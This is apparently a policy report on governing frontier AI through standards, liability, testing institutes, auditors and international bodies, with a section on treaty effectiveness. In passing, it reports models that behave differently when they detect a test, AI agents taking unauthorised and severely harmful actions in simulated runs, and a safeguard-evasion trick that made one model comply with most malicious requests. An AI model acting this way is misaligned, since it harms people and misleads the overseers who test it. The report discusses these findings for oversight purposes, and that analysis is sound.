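Some industries use a third kind of standard because they cannot measure the result directly. Nobody can fly an aircraft for long enough to prove that its software will almost never fail. The aviation standard DO-178C therefore specifies how engineers must develop and check the software, with 71 objectives where a failure could be catastrophic and 26 where it would be minor. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends the standard's documentation and outside validation as a model for AI, but recognises that AI, unlike aircraft software, can gain abilities nobody foresaw. Aviation engineers must also trace each piece of code to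 a written requirement, which nobody can do for the billions of weights in a language model.

### A pass mark for help with biological weapons

A committee that wanted a performance standard on whether a model helps novices make biological weapons could not test this by asking anyone to make one. It would have to choose a harmless substitute task and settle at least the following points.

| Choice | One possible rule | Why it matters |
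|---|---|---|
| Task | A harmless laboratory procedure that needs similar skills | Written questions test knowledge but not practical ability |
| Participants | Volunteers with no university training in biology | A model may help beginners much more than experts |
| Comparison | Half use the model and half use only the internet | The difference isolates what the model adds |
| Model version | Test with safeguards off, then with them on | Users may find ways around the safeguards after release |
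| Effort | Fixed hours and tools, with prompts from skilled testers | A half-hearted test makes a dangerous model look safe |
| Pass mark | The success rate rises by less than 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence | Otherwise each developer draws its own line |
| Tester | An accredited laboratory that the developer does not control | Developers gain from a favourable result |
| Consequence | No release after a failure until the model passes a new test | A failure without a consequence is only information |
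| Retesting | After each major update to the model or its tools | A small change can add a dangerous ability |

The pass mark alone would require a large trial. If 10% of the internet-only group succeed and each group has 50 people, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 50), or 6 percentage points. Even if both groups did equally well, the test could not rule out a rise of nearly 10 points. The test would need about 445 people in each group to give a model that provided no help an 80% chance of passing. A developer that releases several models a year would press for a quicker test, such as a written exam, which measures less.

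Statistics cannot determine where to set the pass mark. A model that raised novices' success rate from 1% to 2% would pass comfortably, yet it would double the expected number of successful attackers. To set the mark, a standards committee would need to estimate how many people might attempt an attack and decide how many deaths society should risk for the model's benefits, which engineers have no special authority to decide.

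If the committee published the test materials, developers could train their models on them and attackers might learn from them. But in 2024 the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in access to standards that form part of EU law. The committee could publish the method and let an accredited laboratory keep the materials secret. The Commission's checklist for such standards also requires reproducible tests that leave no room for arbitrary choices. That requirement is hard to meet for AI tests, because results depend on how skilfully the testers prompt a model and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

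Experts are fairly optimistic about safety thresholds for AI models. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 specialists on 27 safety measures. One was a red line, set by a third party, that would halt the development or deployment of a model that crossed it. Between 51% and 78% agreed that it would reduce risk, depending on the type of risk, and 97% thought it technically feasible. The survey assumed that each measure would be required by law and overseen by competent regulators, so its results are weak evidence about voluntary standards. Only about six of the respondents worked in industry. Halting at a red line may also be feasible even if nobody can reliably measure which models have crossed it.

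### The case for standards

The best argument for standards is that they turn vague duties into acts an inspector can check. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. An inspector cannot tell from that wording whether a test with 20 volunteers is enough, but a standard can set a minimum number. Careful companies also benefit, because they know when they have done enough and can point to rivals that have done less.

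Standards can also spread across borders without a treaty. Developers in San Francisco and Shenzhen can follow the same ISO standard even if their governments disagree on other matters. World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, which gives governments a reason to adopt them.

The EU did not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 into law, however. The Commission concluded that the standard could not satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system because it uses a different definition of "risk". ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage every threat to its own objectives and still endanger other people. JTC 21 wrote a separate European standard for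 this reason.

An agency or committee can update a standard without a legislature. NIST issued its supplement on generative AI 18 months after the original framework, without a vote in Congress. By contrast, California's legislature must act to change SB 53's computing threshold.

### How an optional standard gains force

Statutes can refer to standards without making them compulsory. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how their safety frameworks incorporate national and international standards, but does not require them to comply with any. A Texas law in force since January 2026 can protect a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review if the company also substantially complies with NIST's generative AI supplement or a similar framework.

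The EU gives companies a stronger incentive to follow standards, the presumption of conformity. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following the standard complies with the legal duties it covers. A company may use another method but must then prove that it works. This gives considerable power to the private committees that write the standards. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that these "harmonised" standards are part of EU law. The Commission remains responsible for checking them and can withdraw a reference.

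The presumption could become dangerous if a standard set a test that became inadequate for later models. A developer could pass the outdated test and keep its legal protection until the Commission restricted or withdrew its reference to the standard. The European Parliament and member states can formally object to a deficient standard, but only if someone notices the problem.

Buyers can require a standard by contract. American federal agencies generally buy cloud services only from providers that meet security controls based on a NIST publication, although no law requires other cloud companies to adopt them. A similar rule for AI could take effect quickly, but it would not affect a developer that did not want government business.

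Insurers can also make standards a condition of cover. In the 1890s American fire insurers funded the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of risk management can reduce liability and make insurance easier to obtain. An insurer covering AI risks could likewise require ISO/IEC 42001 certification, though without data on past claims it could only guess how much certification lowers the risk of a claim.

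### Reasonable care in court

*Catastrophic Liability* argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in the United States through negligence law. It relies on a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not having a working radio receiver on board. Most tugs lacked one at the time, but the court ruled against the owner because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. Courts therefore judge whether a defendant took reasonable care, which may require more than the industry's usual practice.

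Kierans and colleagues apply this reasoning to NIST's advice to have a plan for halting a dangerous system. NIST consulted widely and has a reputation for fairness, so a court would probably regard its advice as reasonable. AI companies have also publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks, and the White House commitments of 2023 named the NIST framework as an example of shared standards. Many frontier developers nevertheless appeared to have no plan for halting a dangerous system. Kierans and colleagues conclude that these developers may already have breached their duty of care.

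American courts do accept voluntary standards as evidence, so the first part of the argument is sound, but the conclusion is less secure. NIST tells organisations to apply the framework as best suits their needs, so a developer could argue that it reasonably left out one suggestion among hundreds. A victim would also have to prove that a plan would have prevented the harm. Developers can also easily follow the advice in form only. At least twelve had published safety frameworks by 2025, so a court would more likely have to decide whether a plan was adequate and whether the company followed it than whether one existed.

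The tugboat case also limits how much protection a standard can give. A court can find a published standard careless, just as it can a common practice, so a developer that followed NIST's advice might still be found negligent if it ignored an inexpensive extra precaution. This is an advantage for reducing catastrophic risk, because it discourages companies from doing only what the standard requires. Kierans and colleagues propose capping the liability of certified developers, on the model of the Price-Anderson Act, which would weaken that incentive.

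### The EU Code of Practice

As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to the updated edition of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A Code of Practice serves in their place. Independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. They finished about two months late, but in less than a third of the time an ISO standard usually takes.

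By August 2025, 26 companies had signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer had signed.

The safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk and contains ten commitments. A signatory must write a safety framework and examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must define in advance what level of risk it will accept and may not proceed with a model whose risks exceed that level. It must protect the model from theft and misuse, normally use independent evaluators, and give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release.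 It must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

Much of this resembles a management standard. Commitment 8, for example, requires a company to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment and adds a detailed checklist. The Code is itself a guide to the Act, so companies now have two layers of guidance. The extra detail may be necessary to make a broad duty checkable, but it also shows how much the Code leaves open. Most importantly, each company still sets its own limit on acceptable risk, as under SB 53.

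The Act's duties bind every provider of a covered model, whether or not it signs the Code. Signing gives a company an accepted way to show compliance. The Commission has told signatories that it will focus on whether they follow the Code, while other providers must explain their own methods and can expect more questions. It can also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But European Parliament Research points out that only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. A company that follows the Code therefore has less legal certainty than one that follows such a standard. A company gains less by leaving the Code than by abandoning a voluntary pledge, because the Act still applies to it.

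### Late standards and postponed duties

When a law depends on standards that do not yet exist, the standards can be late and then rushed, as happened in the EU with other AI systems. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on "high-risk" systems by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to save time (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the committee would skip the formal vote on a standard if the public enquiry went well. It would leave any comments from the enquiry to the next version, so a standard could be published with known objections unresolved.

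The first standard arrived in October 2026, 41 months after the original request. It covers quality management, and companies that follow it gain a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). It sets requirements for how a company organises its work but does not set a threshold that a model must pass. The other standards were still in development.

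The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and education from August 2026 to December 2027. It moved the duties for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) attributes the postponement to late standards and to member states that had not yet appointed the necessary authorities. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU merely bought itself time. The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another extension if standards are late again.

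The postponed duties cover some AI used in critical infrastructure, but they are not the ones aimed at catastrophic risk. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates. These models had no harmonised standards either, but companies could follow the Code instead. A legislature that relies on standards can therefore keep to its timetable by preparing a substitute. The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" for high-risk systems if standards fail, but in February 2026 the Commission was not planning to do so.

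The delay may also change the standardisation system itself. The Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

### Industry's weight on the committees

In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated JTC 21. It also objected that the public could not see the members' affiliations or the committee's minutes. The Commission replied that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee, according to a questionnaire begun in March 2025. Outsiders cannot check either claim, because the Commission has no official statistics and the membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. A headcount would also not measure influence,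 and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with clients in the industry.

One person who helps draft the standards for the EU AI Act also advises companies that will have to comply with it, and disclosed both roles in Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a Norwegian article that urged companies to keep preparing during the Act's postponement. People with both roles may know best what works in practice, but they may also profit from complicated rules. Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose their clients.

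The Commission defends industry's central role by arguing that drafting requires technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. To partly offset industry's influence, it funds the four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. Its grants to them average about €4.2 million a year in total, which covers standards in every field, not only AI. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about how AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

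Conflicts of interest would be harder to avoid in writing a standard on catastrophic risk. Few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and many of them work for the companies whose models might fail the tests. Requiring them to disclose their interests would not provide independent experts. A standards committee could recruit some from government testing institutes, if governments have given the institutes enough staff and access to the models.

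## Institutions that test, inspect and coordinate

A law against releasing dangerous models and a company's promise not to release them both depend on someone being able to tell whether a model is dangerous. Few judges or legislators could do that, and developers have a commercial interest in the answer. This is the best argument for building independent testing bodies, whatever rules are adopted.

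Such a body can also update its findings after a law is passed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that AI models can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Over two years, the first rate means an eightfold increase and the second about a 34-fold one. Two newer models then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend. A statute with safeguards based on the November figure would have been out of date in three months, whereas the institute only had to publish a new figure.

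### The British and American institutes

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak established AISI in November 2023. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Jones, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026), so it answers to a minister. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, renamed it in February 2025 and told Parliament that "Security" described its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks better than "Safety" did. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, a large number for a government body in this field.

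AISI has tested over 30 models, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, and its findings have led developers to change models before release. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with unreleased configurations and internal security information, as Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). The researchers tried to defeat early versions of the safeguards, and Anthropic used the results to improve them.

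One of AISI's published tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which human experts would need about 20 hours to complete. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at hacking, completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version completed it in six of ten. With so few attempts, two equally capable versions would differ by at least this much more than a third of the time. But the later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before.

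The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and signed its first voluntary testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. CAISI needs no agreement to test a model whose weights anyone can download. In September 2025 it reported that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison.

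### A voluntary scheme with export controls behind it

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave federal agencies 60 days to create a testing scheme for the most capable models. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) describes the scheme's two parts. Classified tests determine which models count as "covered frontier models", and a voluntary framework then lets the government examine those models for 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the administration shortened this after industry objected. Developers do not need clearance to release a model, and because the threshold is classified, they may not know in advance whether a model meets it.

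The scheme is less voluntary in practice than on paper, because the government has other powers over the same companies. Ten days after the order, the government directed Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over fears that users could get round their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*. The government let more than 100 American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the export controls four days later. By then, Anthropic had offered the US government expanded early access to its models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

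The threat of export controls can therefore secure access that the executive order only requests, but it is a crude method. Anthropic maintained that officials had found at most a narrow weakness, and a published test by an independent body could have helped settle the disagreement. Slaughter and May's article also reports concern that a small number of officials make these decisions. For instance, Amazon reportedly raised its worries about Mythos with the Treasury Secretary, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the approach volatile.

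### The Mythos 5.1 case

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations. The *Financial Times* then reported that the company had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the claim that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute in this way. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim. When a member of Parliament asked in January which companies had given AISI early access, the minister, Narayan, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on the models it tests (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

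Neither side publicly confirmed the report in September. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic gave no public explanation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on testing the two models, states that the company ran most evaluations itself and also engaged outside evaluators, including METR. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, reports that three private firms tried to defeat Fable 5.1's safeguards. Anthropic therefore had time for some outside testing.

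American policy may explain the decision. In its launch post, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and promised to work with the US government on wider access. But Ticong points out that AISI tested Mythos 5 despite similar limits. AISI's findings may also explain the decision. In August the institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 122 test runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, and Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations while it tightened its controls. A company could delay such tests out of caution or to avoid another embarrassing report, but nothing public shows whether either motive played a part.

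AISI could still examine Fable 5.1 as any customer can, and the two models have identical weights. But when Fable's filters detect a sensitive request, they can pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1's results on hacking tasks nearly match the older model's. A tester without special access would learn how well the filters work but little about what the model could do if someone stole its weights and ran it without the filters. Testers can also study a developer's documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compared Anthropic's reporting with that of OpenAI and Google but did not evaluate the models.

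The missed test mattered most for Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI had seen the earlier model misbehave, but it could not check the new result before launch, while Anthropic could still change the safeguards. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI, so American tests may not fully replace British ones.

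### What a right of access would add

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote on X that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". He wants governments to make independent testing compulsory. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants AISI to have a statutory basis, and OpenAI has suggested giving it a central role in a new British regime, according to Mondaq.

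A British statute could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK. It would not cover Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. It could cover the same weights through Fable 5.1 if it required access to the underlying model as well as the finished product. But an American order like the one in June, which barred foreign nationals even inside the United States, would put Anthropic under conflicting duties. A developer could also leave the British market. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and he calls any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious".

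The EU has a larger market and has already written a right of access into law. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint outside experts, demand access to the model or its source code, and fine a company that refuses. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has had to negotiate for access instead. It began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, and it still had no access to Mythos 5.1. The Commission's power may not extend to a model that a company keeps out of the EU, and the Commission needs testers as skilled as AISI's to use that power well.

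### California's registered auditors

Private auditors could add to the small number of people who can check a frontier developer. California's AB 1405 sets rules for them. From January 2029, only registered auditors may check whether a company has the internal controls that state law requires for its AI systems. An auditor may not review its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. Each report must describe the audit's limitations and state whether the company followed its own safety standards. The state can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

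SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organisations". To qualify, an auditor must show the state that it can assess AI risks and choose sound methods for doing so. It must then report each year on those methods and its funding. An audit under SB 813 can help a developer limit its liability, but Mondaq finds the wording unclear: an audit "is relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from a model.

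Governor Newsom's order of September 2026 gives officials until May 2027 to publish the criteria for the higher tier. It also set a deadline of 16 November 2026 for recommendations on embedded verifiers and on a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. Even on this faster timetable, registration will become compulsory in California two years after companies hire auditors under the White House Accord and one year after Illinois's mandatory audits start.

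### Who pays and chooses the checker

AB 1405 forbids many conflicts of interest but leaves the most basic one, which is that the company chooses and pays its own auditor. The small number of frontier developers makes this worse, because an auditing firm with two of them as clients would lose half of that income if it offended one.

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much the method of paying auditors can matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. The researchers randomly selected a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had others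 recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was actually above it, and the plants reduced their pollution.

A state could adapt the central fund to AI by charging developers a fee and assigning their auditors. Rechecking results would be harder than it is for smoke, which a second laboratory can measure again with standard equipment, because two competent teams may get different results from the same AI model. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors, which does not yet exist. *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) suggests that large customers, investors and insurers could include safety criteria in their own checks on developers.

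Public funding means a tester doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it removes only part of the conflict of interest. A developer that controls access to its models can still choose who tests them by refusing to cooperate, so a government institute has a reason to stay on good terms with companies. Jobs can also tie public bodies to developers. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised concern about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who took a global lobbying role with Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research.

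The same questions apply to the evaluators that companies have pledged to admit. When Dario Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic committed to letting them work inside the company without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An on-site evaluator could see a model during training and while only employees use it, two periods that a test just before release misses. But the company could pick friendly evaluators, restrict what they see or end the arrangement. Evaluators may also become less critical if they work beside the same people every day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at each nuclear power plant, but it employs them itself and normally moves them within seven years. An embedded AI evaluator would need a similar outside employer, and permission to warn the government without asking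 the company first.

### Four designs for an international body

A national institute can do little about models that foreign developers build and keep in their own countries. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) examines four kinds of international body that might help. The team included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as academics.

| Proposed body | Task | Precedent | Nearest counterpart in late 2026 |
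|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on benefits and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | UN scientific panel |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization | Network of national institutes, without power to check compliance |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | None |
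| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers models and computing power for joint safety work | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Small research funds |

A scientific commission would fail if it had too little science to summarise or if governments controlled its conclusions. The IPCC's assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers, whereas research on the risks of advanced AI is thin. There is also no long-established discipline to resist political pressure if states nominate the experts. Ho and colleagues think the aim is worthwhile but suspect that smaller, less formal panels may be needed to keep up with the technology.

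The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over the objections of the United States. The members serve as individuals and write annual reports that may not prescribe policy, and their work excludes military AI. The panel has no right to test models, so it depends on published research and what companies disclose. A companion forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings governments together to discuss AI but cannot bind them.

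The standards and oversight organisation would fail if its standards came too late, if the leading AI states stayed out, or if it tried to supervise ordinary software that billions of people already use. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could refuse AI imports from countries the organisation had not certified, just as they can close their airspace to flights from countries without the aviation body's certification. A stricter agreement that limited what governments themselves develop would be harder to reach, because each government would fear that others would cheat secretly and that inspectors would learn its secrets.

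The network of national institutes, which ten governments and the EU's AI Office began building in 2024, does a small part of this work. Its members compare testing methods and run joint tests, but they cannot order a developer or one another to do anything. China is not a member. Ho and colleagues warn that a group of like-minded countries can decide quickly but may then struggle to bring in others. McBride's argument implies a risk among existing members too, because the US government could come to see British-led testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

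Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States and China had agreed to hold a regular dialogue. The US government also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. Unlike the institutes' network, this arrangement includes both of the countries that matter most. But it has no inspectors or agreed standards, and either president could end it.

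A body that shares access to advanced models could spread the danger it was meant to reduce, because a model that can find weaknesses in a power grid's software can help attackers as well as defenders. Many poorer countries would also need training and infrastructure before they could benefit much from access. Ho and colleagues hoped that such a body might use advanced models to repair critical infrastructure before attackers could exploit it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing does this privately by giving selected organisations access to Mythos so they can fix their own systems. The company and the US government decide who takes part, so countries outside the United States have no guarantee of being included.

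The joint safety project would fail if developers refused to give it access to their models. It could also do harm by drawing safety researchers away from the companies, where they can influence the most advanced systems directly. Existing efforts are far smaller than CERN. One of them, the Alignment Project, is a research fund of about £15 million that AISI launched with Canadian and private partners in July 2025.

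No existing body can check whether a state has kept its commitments. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, inventoried international initiatives in *Global Governance of AI* and found none that covered compliance.

### The nuclear analogy

People who want such checks often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors look for the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Ho and colleagues mention its inspections as a partial analogy for visits to large data centres. The IAEA's authority comes from treaty obligations. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept its safeguards, and its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council. An AI agency with the same laboratories and staff but no such treaty would have to wait to be invited, as AISI does.

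Nuclear material is also easier for inspectors to track than AI models. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. Inspectors could count AI chips too, but once a developer has used the chips to train a model, a thief can copy the weights onto a set of hard drives, whereas plutonium can't be copied. The computing cost of reaching a given level of performance also falls about tenfold every two years, according to estimates cited by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, a $1 billion training run would cost $1 million after six years, and inspectors who watched only the largest data centres would miss it.

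The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers from compulsory safeguards, including inspections. If AI inspections followed the same pattern, they would exempt the United States and China and apply mainly to countries with no frontier developer.

The IAEA's history supports building an institution before the law is ready. The agency opened in 1957, but the treaty that made its inspections compulsory for most countries entered into force only in 1970. Before then, it trained inspectors and developed its methods by checking particular reactors and materials, often because a supplier had made inspection a condition of the sale. The few countries that control the supply of advanced AI chips could set a similar condition for large buyers without waiting for a treaty.

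## Does legal force change behaviour? Evidence from treaties and other industries

Nuclear inspections began before the treaty that made them compulsory, so it is unclear how much the treaty added. Advocates of law think legal force matters most when keeping a promise puts the party that made it at a disadvantage. A company can drop a pledge once a rival overtakes it, but a legal duty still applies. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* calls treaties the strongest governance tool because they hold every state to the same obligations and leave careless suppliers of synthetic DNA no safe haven. Sceptics reply that governments and companies accept only duties they would have kept anyway. If they are right, a law could be fully obeyed without changing anyone's behaviour.

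AI law is too new to settle whether legal force changes behaviour, and the major developers were publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. Older treaties and other industries have longer records.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) was the first statistical review of research on whether treaties work. The team searched 11 databases and found 224 studies among 24,096 records that quantified a treaty's effects, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to an interview in Nautilus.

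The review found that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects, but it found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results, including an increase in child labour. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a trade treaty, did more to reduce child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards because they face few consequences for ignoring them.

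The team also compared complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement (such as financial sanctions or expulsion) in treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement was associated with better results. This is a reason to doubt the effectiveness of AI agreements that rely on reports and meetings, such as the Council of Europe's convention.

Studies that measured a treaty's effects from the day a government signed it found the largest ones. Those that started from ratification found much smaller effects, and those that started when the treaty became binding found none. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiating and signing a treaty may influence governments more than the legal obligation does. But a government that expects to be bound may change its policies in advance, and a study that starts when the treaty becomes binding would miss those changes.

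The review also covers only 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence. Failure to find an effect doesn't prove there was none, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have not studied many treaties rigorously enough. The most important limit is that governments choose which treaties to join and whether to include sanctions, and they may accept sanctions mainly where they already intend to comply. Simmons, a political scientist who studies treaties, warns that almost all research on their influence has serious problems of this kind.

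### Why good compliance can mislead

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras, so she counts wrong notes at their concerts and at those of a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, and she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

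Governments can likewise choose treaties they will find easy to obey. Some scholars had observed that states usually comply with treaties despite weak enforcement. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, lack of capacity or unexpected change, and favoured technical help and transparency over punishment. Downs and colleagues replied that states generally comply, but that most treaties are shallow. They define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

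Their model shows why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Suppose a country gains G by cheating for one period, and its partners respond by withdrawing their own cooperation for T periods, which costs it L each time. If a loss one period later counts for only a fraction δ of a loss today, cheating does not pay as long as

G ≤ L × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

With δ at 0.95, two periods of punishment deter cheating if the gain is no more than 1.85 times L. Permanent punishment raises the limit to 19 times L. As a treaty becomes more demanding, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperation. In the paper's example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A 5% cut needs two periods of punishment to support it, and even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

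Some arms control treaties required little of the countries that signed them. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited launchers and bombers but left room for a 50–70% increase in nuclear weapons. In trade, by contrast, governments strengthened enforcement as they agreed to remove more barriers. Under GATT, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, while under the World Trade Organization a ruling stands unless every member rejects it.

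Oil tankers provide a more direct test. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which were expensive and took up cargo space. Ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and each day of detention cost its operator about $20,000. Compliance became almost perfect. The new rule made breaches easier to see and more expensive, so it is unclear how much each change contributed, but the case shows that a demanding legal duty can work.

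Some deep treaties had no enforcement provisions, including one in the 1980s that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles in Europe and a later one that cut nuclear warheads by 40%. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet collapse had changed what Moscow wanted. This is plausible, but it makes their theory that deep treaties need enforcement harder to refute, because some change in circumstances precedes almost every deep treaty. They concede that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement has.

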